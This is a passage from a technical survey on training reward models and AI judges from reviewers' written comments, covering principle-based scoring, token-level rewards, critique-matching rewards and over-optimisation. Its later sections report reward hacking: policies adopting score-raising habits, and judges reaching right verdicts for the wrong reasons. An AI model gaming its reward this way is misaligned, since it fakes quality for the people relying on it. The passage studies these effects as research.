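Here s is the response's score on criterion cₖ, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Suppose every weight is 1. An answer that is clear and puts the pharmacist first, but calls the combination safe, scores 2. A muddled answer with the right warning and the pharmacist in the last line scores 1. The second answer scores higher only if accuracy has a greater weight than the other two criteria combined. The reviewer could have told the developer that the false reassurance mattered most, but her yes-or-no labels don't record how much each criterion matters.

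### Training the reward model

NVIDIA avoids choosing weights by scoring one principle at a time. Its reward model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, reads the conversation, the response and a principle, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". The score is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, the score is 2.2. At 0.5 the score is 0, and at 0.1 it is −2.2. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score can be interpreted on its own, because a positive value means the model rates the response as more likely than not to satisfy the principle. A developer can also score clarity and accuracy separately to see which one lowered a response's standing. Scoring requires generating only one token and takes less than a tenth of a second.

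The researchers compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on reviewers' rankings of the same responses. They used two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, mostly based on correctness. They also tested two versions that used a fixed principle.

| Training labels | Question asked at test time | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
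|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings (Bradley–Terry) | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no for helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| All extracted principles | Accuracy of information, every time | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| All extracted principles | A principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full method beats the Bradley–Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. Most of the RM-Bench gain comes from the benchmark's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate presentation. The full method gets 80.5% of these right, compared with 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model does better on the easy pairs, at 89.2% to 85.5%. Learning to answer a question about accuracy seems to make a model less likely to rate a worse response higher because of its formatting.

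### How much of the gain comes from the comments

The fixed-principle tests help separate the effect of the training labels from the effect of asking a suitable question. When the researchers ask only about accuracy, the model trained on all the principles keeps 3.4 points of its 5.1-point gain on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, it keeps 2.0 points of its 7.4-point gain and does slightly worse than the model trained on helpfulness alone, so most of the JudgeBench gain depends on choosing a different principle for each category.

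Comments are partly responsible for that too, because training on many principles lets the model answer different questions. But small changes in a principle's wording have a suspiciously large effect on scores. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the model scores 74.0 when the principle is "accuracy" and 70.1 when it is "accuracy of information". On maths questions, it scores 82.1 with "correctness of answer" and 76.8 with "accuracy of information". These phrases mean almost the same thing, so the differences are probably due to chance or quirks of the model.

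For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, Wang and colleagues chose the principle "ethical compliance", which scores 74.5, compared with 69.4 for "accuracy of information". They say they used the principle that best described each category, but "ethical compliance" has no obvious connection with logic. If they tried several principles on the benchmark and kept the highest-scoring one, the result overstates how well the method would work on new questions, where a developer has no answer key for tuning the wording.

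The experiment also lacks a comparison with principles that didn't come from comments. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) draws up a checklist from the user's instruction and scores the response on each item, without reviewers' comments. Training NVIDIA's model on such criteria would show whether it needs reviewers' judgements or just practice in answering specific questions. The full method's advantage over Bradley–Terry also shrinks with a smaller base model, to only 1.1 points on each benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B.

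NVIDIA built a third benchmark, PrincipleBench, to test whether reward models can judge qualities other than correctness. In each of its 487 cases, all three human annotators agreed that one response satisfies a given principle and the other doesn't. The new model scored 91.6% and the Bradley–Terry model 89.5%, a gap of about ten cases. The Bradley–Terry model isn't given the principle, so its high score suggests that the response that satisfied the principle was usually the better one overall. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of cases where qualities conflict, as in a clear but dangerous answer about ibuprofen.

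### From the reward model to the policy

NVIDIA next used the labels to train a policy, Qwen3-32B, which raised its Arena Hard v2 score from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley–Terry reward model instead raised the score only to 47.5.

This comparison changes both the labels and the type of reward model. The reward model behind the higher score was a generative version that reasons in writing before it answers yes or no, whereas the Bradley–Terry model outputs a number directly. Some of the 8.1-point gain may therefore come from the written reasoning rather than the yes-or-no labels. The generative version took about 20 times as much computing to train as the one-token version and takes over ten seconds to score a response. The researchers also trained another policy, Llama 3.3 70B, with the one-token reward model, and its score rose from 5.7 to 11.9. They report no Bradley–Terry run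 for that policy, so there is no comparison in which neither reward model reasons in writing.

Training on these labels carries a further risk, because the policy isn't given any principle and the reward model scores its answers to each prompt only on the principle attached to that example. If "clarity" is the only label left for the ibuprofen question, the reward model will reward clear answers, whether or not they are safe. Other prompts will reward accuracy, and the policy may carry that over, but a developer should still add accuracy as a label to every medical prompt, even if no reviewer mentioned it.

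### Labels on parts of a response

A yes-or-no principle applies to the whole response. Labels on individual passages can also show the policy where it went wrong.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues collected such labels without converting any prose, by having workers highlight and classify errors. They used the labels to train three reward models. One gave each part of a sentence +1 or −1 for relevance, another gave each sentence +1 or −1 for factual accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. The policy, a small model that answered questions from supplied passages, received a weighted sum of the three scores as its reward.

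The specific labels were easier to predict than overall preferences. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. The difference between the trained policies was smaller. In 200 cases, people preferred the policy trained on specific labels 30.5% of the time and the one trained on overall preferences 24.5% of the time, with the rest tied. Chance could easily produce that gap. The evidence was clearer for particular faults such as incompleteness, where the policy trained on specific labels gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%.

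Wu and colleagues ran a separate experiment to isolate the benefit of knowing where in a text a problem occurs. They trained GPT-2 with rewards from an existing toxicity detector, given either once for the whole text or after every sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

Separate reward models also let developers see and adjust trade-offs. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, because the policy copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the accuracy model, the policy answered more directly but made up more facts. Developers still have to choose how much weight to give each reward model, since the workers' highlights don't determine this.

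In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of each response and quote the phrases it praised or criticised. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce both the critique and the quotations. During reinforcement learning, each token in a praised phrase receives a reward of +1, each token in a criticised phrase receives −1, and all others receive 0. For the ibuprofen answer, this would penalise the words that call the combination safe and reward the plain explanation.

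One experiment used human comments from the 5,000 Reddit posts that Scheurer and colleagues had collected. It scored the model's summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person.

| Training method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Imitating revisions (ILF) | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per summary | 0.262 |
| Text2Grad with human comments | 0.286 |
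| Text2Grad with GPT-4o's critiques | 0.291 |

Human comments and GPT-4o's critiques worked about equally well, and both beat a single score. But a summary can share many words with the human version and still be misleading, so these results don't show which summaries readers would prefer.

The reasons in a critique seem to help even though the policy never sees them. When GPT-4o labelled phrases without first explaining its judgement, ROUGE-L fell to 0.275, and the average on programming tests fell from 66.1% to 59.2%, below the 62.5% for a single score.

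The fine-tuned reward model reproduced GPT-4o's labels poorly. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens it marked as bad were ones that GPT-4o had marked, and it found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. Wang and colleagues argue, reasonably, that missing a fault does less harm than penalising good text, but the model also often penalises text that GPT-4o did not criticise. People who checked 100 cases from each dataset judged the labels more favourably, accepting between 82% and 94% of them.

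Omissions are harder to label because missing text can't be highlighted, and most of the comments on the Reddit summaries were about omissions. Text2Grad instead marks less important phrases that the missing fact could replace. In one example, GPT-4o's critique was that a summary left out a writer's fear of rejection, and it marked "first time author" as a bad phrase, although nothing was wrong with it. Comments about position cause a similar problem. If the reward model marks the ibuprofen answer's last line as bad, the policy may learn to drop the mention of the pharmacist rather than move it earlier. Scoring the whole response for completeness, as Wu and colleagues did, and for order avoids both problems.

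The boundaries of a highlight are also somewhat arbitrary. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) gives examples in which annotators noticed the same unsupported claim but highlighted different amounts of text, and others in which one annotator marked nothing. Developers can also get token-level rewards without comments. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model to turn rejected responses into preferred ones, and penalised the tokens where the policy's answer differed from the reward model's output. Comments are therefore worth collecting only if they locate faults that a comparison of two responses wouldn't reveal.

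### How much a set of labels can hold

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of people's feedback on agents remains after it is converted into labels. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as browsing websites. One language model split each comment into separate points and linked each point to something the agent had done. A second grouped similar points into metrics, such as "navigation accuracy", and a third scored the agents +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each metric.

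The researchers then measured coverage, the share of the original points that matched a metric with the same verdict. With the best set of metrics, coverage was 88% on two web-browsing datasets and 60% on a set of social conversations. Coverage levelled off at between six and ten metrics, so adding more wouldn't have recovered the rest. Points that fit no common category are the most likely to be lost, and more varied tasks produce more of them.

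Even when a metric or principle covers a point made in a comment, the point loses its detail. Zhu and colleagues kept some of that detail by including examples of good and bad behaviour in each metric's definition, and coverage fell by up to 30% without these examples. A developer could do the same for NVIDIA's principles. An "accuracy" principle for medical answers might include the false reassurance about ibuprofen as an example of failure, to show what sort of error the reward model should detect.

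Requiring consensus discards more of the feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators review the same 100 items and found almost no agreement on which exact passages to mark or why. They warn against interpreting this as disagreement, because the annotators weren't asked to list every fault, and people often leave out points that they would accept if someone else raised them. NVIDIA's filter would discard such points when only one reviewer raised them. It would be better to show each reviewer the others' points and ask whether they agree. This takes more work than comparing phrases automatically, but a developer could reserve it for objections about safety or facts, where a lone reviewer's point is most worth considering.

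Labels lose less important information when comments concern common qualities such as clarity and relevance. Many reviewers can judge these qualities, mistakes are seldom dangerous, and the reward model can check millions of responses cheaply. For specialist corrections, developers should keep the full comment, since its suggested fix can still guide a revision. They can also use its reasons to train the reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a strong reason to do so: generative reward models trained only on preference labels can produce the right verdict by chance, without a sound critique.

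## Training a reward model to give the reviewer's reasons

A generative reward model, or judge, reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique of them and says which is better. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding every verdict that agrees with the reviewer's preference. Because only two verdicts are possible, a judge that guesses gets the reward half the time. Suppose a judge spots the real difference between two answers in 40% of cases and guesses in the other 60%. It will be right 70% of the time, and three in every seven right verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training on verdicts alone reinforces the critiques that accompany lucky guesses as strongly as the sound ones.

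In the ibuprofen example, a reviewer might prefer the muddled answer with the right warning to the clear one that wrongly calls the combination safe. If the judge picks the muddled answer because it is longer, it still gets the full reward, and training makes it more likely to favour length next time.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

In January 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often models acting as judges reach the correct verdict but give reasons that don't match the reviewer's. It used data from HelpSteer3, whose reviewers had explained each of their rankings in a sentence or two. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared these explanations with the critiques of several judges. The reasons didn't match in about 20 to 30% of correct verdicts. The share was higher for some models, at 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of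 RM-R1, a model trained specifically to judge. On maths problems, where a guess is rarely right, a similar check found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the reviewer preferred. o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini praised the preferred response for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters.

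Training on verdicts alone seems to make the reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge this way, it recovered 21% of the reviewers' points, down from 25%. The share of its own points that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-14B. The model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

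### Rewarding agreement with the comment

A developer could try to solve this by asking a language model whether each critique is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, whose method is called RM-NLHF, tests this on 49 hand-labelled critiques. GPT-5-mini classified only 49% of them correctly. When it compared the main points of each critique with the reviewer's comment, it got 86% right. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 73% to 92%. The comments evidently contained information that the models couldn't reliably work out from the two responses.

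RM-NLHF therefore uses the comment to score the critique:

1. GPT-5-mini lists the main arguments in the reviewer's comment and in the judge's critique, leaving out minor points. If the reviewer identified a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that error counts on the reviewer's side.
2. It counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point, favourable or unfavourable, about the same response.
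3. It calculates precision, the share of the judge's arguments that match, and recall, the share of the reviewer's arguments that the judge found. It combines them into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
4. A right verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns 0, whatever the reasons, and output in the wrong format earns −1.

Suppose the reviewer's comment on the ibuprofen answers identifies one fatal error, the false reassurance. A judge that finds this error and makes one other main argument has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 and it gets the bonus. If it makes two other arguments, its precision drops to 1/3 and its F1 to exactly 0.5, which is too low to get the bonus. The rule discourages padding, but it can also penalise a judge for correct observations that the reviewer didn't make.

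The researchers first rewarded recall alone, and the judge learned to list as many criticisms as it could. Rewarding F1 instead prevented that, but in long training runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to give a score of zero to any critique that repeated itself.

It makes sense to withhold the bonus after a wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts almost never came with reasons that matched the reviewer's, so an apparent match is suspect. When the researchers dropped this condition, the judge's average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

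### Scoring critiques where no comment exists

Most preference data have no comments. Of the 164,000 pairs used to train RM-NLHF's judge, only 36,000 had comments. Giving the bonus on those pairs and rewarding only the verdict on the rest worked worse than ignoring the comments. The researchers attribute this to the conflict between the two reward rules.

They solved this with a second model, MetaRM, which predicts the reward a critique would have received if its comparison had a human comment. MetaRM has the same architecture as the judge, except that its last layer outputs a number. It takes the question, both responses and the judge's critique as input, and trains on the commented pairs, where the true reward is known. At each step of the judge's training, the researchers first update MetaRM on the judge's latest critiques of commented pairs, then use it to score critiques of the other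 pairs. The updates matter because the judge's critiques change during training, which makes a frozen MetaRM less and less accurate.

In an early test, the researchers hid half of the HelpSteer3 comments and used MetaRM in their place. The judge did about as well as one trained with all the comments. In the full experiment, rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8% instead of 63.4%, but that is the average for only six of the seven. The judge also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, than a judge trained on verdicts alone.

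### Stricter rewards for reasons

RM-NLHF still gives a reward of 1 for a right verdict with worthless reasons. Wang and colleagues multiply the two parts instead:

reward = verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × average precision of the reasons

GPT-5 first splits the reviewer's comment into separate points, and the judge lists its reasons in order of importance. Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the list. If the reviewer made two points and the judge's first and third reasons match them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the second and third reasons match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. A correct verdict with no matching reasons scores 0.

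With this method, called RC-GRPO, the judge recovered 37% of the reviewers' points, up from 25%. Its verdicts also became more accurate. Qwen3-14B averaged 82.9 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench with this reward, compared with 76.8 with verdicts alone, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 84.6, compared with 80.3. A judge trained on RLBFF's yes-or-no principles scored 83.8, which is close enough to suggest that comments can help a judge in more than one form.

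The improvement in reasons transferred poorly to creative writing, where the comments came from different reviewers. The share of the reviewers' points that the judge recovered rose only from 24% to 25%. Training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17%, so rewarding reasons prevented a decline but taught the judge little about what these reviewers noticed.

Lai and colleagues also reward the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons are right. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined the reviewers' comments on each pair into one reference explanation. The rest of the training data had only preference labels, so Gemini generated a reason for each label. The open model GPT-OSS-120B then checked whether the judge's critique captured the reference explanation. For Qwen3-14B, the share of correct HelpSteer3 verdicts with the wrong reasons fell to 29.2%, and accuracy rose slightly, to 76.3%. Much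 of this judge's training rewarded it for matching Gemini's reasons, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of human comments.

### Learning key points from comments

All three methods reduce a comment to a number before it reaches the judge. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this wastes the comment's detail. Its method trains two helper models, one that writes the key points a good critique should cover and one that checks a critique against them.

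The training data contain 12,000 response pairs with human comments and 48,000 without. Qwen3.7-Max, a much larger model, turns each comment into key points. The key-point writer learns by supervised fine-tuning to produce these key points from the question and the two responses, without seeing the comment. The checker learns to label each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. For the ibuprofen answers, the result might look like this.

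| Key point | Judge's critique | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A wrongly calls the combination safe | Says so | Matched |
| Answer B gives the right warning | Says so | Matched |
| Answer A is written more clearly | Says so | Matched |
| Answer A leaves the pharmacist to the last line | Doesn't mention it | Missing |
| Answer B's warning is in a muddled paragraph | Calls answer B well organised | Incorrect |

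If m key points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is 3 and u and e are both 1, so q = 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. This is again an F1 score, with a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5. Adding the missing point would raise q to 0.80, and correcting the false claim would raise it to 0.89. Deleting the false claim would raise it to 0.75, because omitting a point lowers q less than getting it wrong. The reward is 1 + 0.5q if the verdict is right, which is 1.33 in this example, and 0 if the verdict is wrong.

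This reward is useful even when all eight of the judge's sampled critiques reach the right verdict, because the more complete critiques score higher. A verdict-only reward would give all eight the same score, and the judge would learn nothing from them.

The formula doesn't count anything the judge writes that no key point covers, so a false claim about another subject doesn't lower the score. It also weights every key point equally. A critique that misses the false reassurance, and so overlooks the danger to the patient, still scores 0.89 if it matches the other four points, which is higher than the critique in the table. RM-NLHF's rule about fatal errors guards against this.

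The key points also help when all eight critiques reach the wrong verdict. The judge then retries one of them with the key points and their labels in its input. Li and colleagues withhold the right verdict so that the judge can't just switch sides, although a key point such as "Answer A wrongly calls the combination safe" is a strong hint. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one in the group. If it scores q = 0.67, its reward of 1.33 exceeds the group's average by 1.17, and each of the seven failures falls 0.17 below that average. Training then makes the successful critique more likely even when the judge doesn't see the hints, much as self-distillation trains a policy to answer as if it had seen the comment.

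For the 48,000 pairs without comments, the key-point writer has to produce key points without human guidance on what to include. It is trained further with reinforcement learning while the judge is being trained. It writes several sets of key points for each pair, and the checker uses each set to score the judge's critiques. A set earns a higher reward if critiques with correct verdicts score above those with incorrect ones. On commented pairs, the reward also depends on whether the set ranks critiques with equally good verdicts in the same order as the key points from the human comment. So on most of the data, only the reviewers' preferences guide the key points directly, and the comments influence them through what the writer learned earlier.

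### How the training methods compare

Li and colleagues trained two judges with each method and tested their verdicts on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on human comments and verdicts | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
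| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat the verdict-only judge by about three points with both models and scored higher on every benchmark. Only a fifth of the pairs have comments, so applying the lessons from those comments to the other pairs was essential. Removing one part of EnGRICH at a time shows how much each part contributed (the averages are calculated from the published scores).

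| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| No second try after failure | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Score for reasons removed | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Reasons and second tries used only on commented pairs | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Key-point writer frozen after learning from comments | 66.2 | 66.7 |

When the key-point writer was trained only on 12,000 comments, the judges did about as well as those trained on verdicts alone. For its key points to help, the writer needed further training with preference labels to adapt them to other data.

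Li and colleagues also trained judges with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 comments, and the results improved as the number rose. This suggests that the comments matter, but Qwen3.7-Max processed all of them, so judges trained with more comments also had more training examples from a strong model, and the judge trained without comments had none. Having Qwen3.7-Max write key points for the same pairs without seeing the comments would show how much the reviewers contributed.

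The value of the second try is also uncertain. Removing it lowers the score by about a point, but the experiment does not include a second try without hints. That comparison matters because, with only two possible verdicts, another attempt will sometimes succeed by chance.

### Why imitating comments works poorly

Supervised fine-tuning on the comments made Qwen3-4B slightly worse, and it helped Gemma3-12B less than any other method in the comparison. The verdict-only judges trained on five times as many pairs, so comparing them with the fine-tuned judges is unfair. RC-GRPO is a fairer comparison because, like fine-tuning, it learned from both the comments and the verdicts on the same 12,000 pairs. It beat fine-tuning by 4.4 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.4 with Gemma3-12B. Rewarding agreement in meaning therefore worked better than training on the reviewer's exact words when the comments and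 the model being trained were the same.

The loss function probably explains this. Supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally, and most tokens in a comment reflect how it is worded. Suppose a comment has 40 tokens to which the judge gives a probability of 0.3 each, and the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 0.6. The comment adds about 48 to the loss and the verdict adds about 0.5, so roughly 1% of the loss depends on which response is better. The judge can lower the rest by learning how reviewers write, such as their sentence length, favourite adjectives and usual openings. The loss also penalises the judge for making the reviewer's point in different words.

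A reviewer's comment also leaves out most of the work behind it. A reviewer might spend ten minutes looking up ibuprofen and then write, "Response A wrongly says the combination is safe." A judge trained to produce that sentence directly learns to sound certain without checking anything. With reinforcement learning, the judge can reason in its own way and is rewarded if it ends up making the same point as the reviewer.

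Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit every result. On RewardBench 2, which covers facts, maths, safety and following instructions, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 52.3 to 46.2 but raised Gemma3-12B's from 44.1 to 52.9. Perhaps Gemma needed practice judging in the required format more than Qwen did. A developer could test the role of style by having a model rewrite the comments in the judge's usual style, keeping the reviewer's points, and then fine-tuning the judge on them. If the judge improves, the original wording was the problem.

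### Why RM-NLHF's advantage disappeared

In its own paper, RM-NLHF beat verdict-only training by 1.9 points. In Li and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.3 points higher than verdict-only training with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points lower with Gemma3-12B. The benchmarks contain roughly 600 to 2,500 examples each, so chance could move the averages by about half a point, and neither of Li and colleagues' differences is distinguishable from zero. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the discrepancy between the papers, since comparing them on only the six benchmarks that both used gives nearly the same result.

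The amount of training is a more likely cause. The original judge trained for 1,200 steps of 256 pairs, about 307,000 in all, whereas Li and colleagues made one pass through 60,000. They also had a third as many comments and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to each model. RM-NLHF gives just one bit of information about a critique's reasons, so it may need more examples than EnGRICH's graded score.

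The starting models also differed. RM-NLHF's judge began at 52.1%, barely above chance on several benchmarks, while the models in Li and colleagues' tests began at about 63%. A weak judge may have more faults for the comments to correct. But RC-GRPO produced large gains in its own paper with models much stronger than RM-NLHF's.

Finally, Li and colleagues had to reproduce a competing method, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. EnGRICH's three-point lead calls for the same caution because it comes only from its inventors' tests. A fair comparison would train all the methods on the same comments until each stopped improving.

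### Effects on the policy

To test whether the judges improve the model that answers users, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with each Gemma3-12B judge. The judges compare two responses at a time, so the researchers used a tournament to turn these comparisons into a reward for each response. For every prompt, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote eight responses, and each was eliminated after two losses. The winner received a reward of 1, the response in last place received 0, and the others fell in between.

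| Judge's training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH's policy did best on all three tests. The IFEval result is the most convincing because a program checks whether each response follows the instructions. Policies trained with the other judges scored slightly lower on IFEval than the model did before training, and their scores are too close together to rank.

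The papers that propose the competing methods report larger effects. A policy trained with RM-NLHF's judge won 52% of comparisons with one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%. The margin ranged from 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro decided the winner to 5 when Qwen3-Max-Thinking did. The winning policy wrote shorter responses, so length is unlikely to explain its success. A policy trained with Wang and colleagues' judge scored 69.1 on creative writing in Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0 for one trained with a verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, a difference within the margin of error.

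Lai and colleagues compared policies on eight benchmarks. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the average was 61.7 when its training had rewarded reasons and 59.4 when it had rewarded only verdicts. The policies' averages had a correlation of 0.37 with the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with the share of cases in which the judges got both the verdict and the reasons right.

That contrast rests on seven judges, and one of them accounts for most of it. RRM-32B had good accuracy but very poor reasons, and its policy got worse during training. For the other six judges, the published figures give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for accuracy with sound reasons. Checking the reasons can expose an occasional bad judge that accuracy misses, but it may add only a little among ordinary judges.

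Judges can also select answers instead of training a policy. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 77% on its own. This rose to 86% when RM-NLHF's judge picked the best of eight attempts, while a verdict-only judge lowered it to 75%. Automatic tests decide whether a program works, so this result doesn't depend on a language model's opinion.

### Can a language model measure agreement?

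All these methods rely on a language model to decide whether a judge's reasons match a reviewer's, both in training and in evaluation. The evidence that it can do so is limited. RM-NLHF's matcher got 42 of 49 cases right, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 73% to 93%. If the matcher is wrong in one case out of seven, the judge will regularly miss the bonus for good critiques and receive it for bad ones.

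Wang and colleagues computed their agreement scores with two different matchers, a Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1, and the results were almost identical. This suggests that the choice of matcher hardly affects which judge scores higher, but people might still reject the matches, because both models could make the same mistakes.

In the tests by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. It also scored best as a judge, giving the wrong reasons for 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 11.7% for the next best model. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's matching decisions against human annotators, but even accurate matching would give Gemini an advantage if the reference explanations reflected its own way of reasoning.

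The figures also depend heavily on the method of measurement. RM-NLHF found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong reasons in 26% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, while Lai and colleagues found 12%. The best EnGRICH judge passed RM-NLHF's test in 83% of its correct verdicts, but its overlap with the reviewers' full list of points scored only 19 out of 100. Such figures can help rank judges that the same researchers tested in the same way, but they can't establish how often a judge's reasons are wrong.

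A deeper problem is that a comment gives only some of the good reasons for a preference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may be valid, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models mostly agree with the reference explanations. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, the best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the reviewers' points. Reviewers who read the same text often notice different things, so a second reviewer might not score much higher. Without a second reviewer's score for comparison, we can't tell how much of the remaining 60% reflects bad judgement.

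Comments can also be wrong. If a reviewer misses a danger, a judge that prefers the safer answer because of that danger receives no reward. Developers could reduce these errors by asking reviewers to read a sample of the judge's critiques and mark each reason as sound, unsound or beyond their knowledge. These marks would show how often the matcher rejects good reasons, and developers could use them to correct the matcher before training the judge on the rest of the data.

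## Optimising against a reward model learned from comments

A reward model can match reviewers' judgements of existing answers and still be a poor training signal for a policy. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and the policy soon writes answers unlike any the reviewers commented on. The reward model's score can then keep rising while the answers get worse, which is known as over-optimisation.

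### Why a fixed test set misses the problem

Suppose a judge overrates any answer that opens with "Great question", and 1% of the policy's answers open that way. If a developer tests the judge on random pairs of the policy's answers, about 2% of the pairs contain exactly one such opening, and in about half of those the answer with the opening is better anyway. The flaw therefore lowers the judge's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. In training, however, an answer with that opening will usually outscore the rest of its group, so the opening becomes more common whether or not the rest of the answer is good. The judge's test accuracy doesn't change, because the test set still contains the old answers.

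Real policies develop habits in much the same way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Another model they trained on readers' preferences between stories ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

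Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute over-optimisation to distribution shift, where the reward model learns from one population of answers and then scores another. They correct for it by giving more weight to the old preference data that best represent the policy's current answers. This needs no new labels, but it can't help much with answers unlike any the reviewers saw.

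A fixed test of a judge is more informative when the developer uses the judge only to pick among answers from an unchanged policy. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) predict success at that task well. In reinforcement learning, the outcome also depends on whether the judge and the policy come from the same model family. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reason before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out preferences than judges that don't, but that the ranking often reversed when policies were trained against them.

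People can't score every answer in a long training run, so researchers usually study over-optimisation with a simulated reviewer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large "gold" reward model play the reviewer and label the data from which smaller reward models learned. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. More training data reduces the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

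√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation adds risk without adding quality. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 12%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a simulated reviewer, although Aouad and colleagues have yet to test it with people or by training a policy.

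The theory assumes the developer collects all comparisons before training. A developer can instead return to the reviewers during training and ask about the answers the policy has begun to write.

### Training, stopping and asking again

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton tested this approach. Their procedure was a loop:

1. An expert writes feedback on a sample of the policy's current answers and scores them from 0 to 100.
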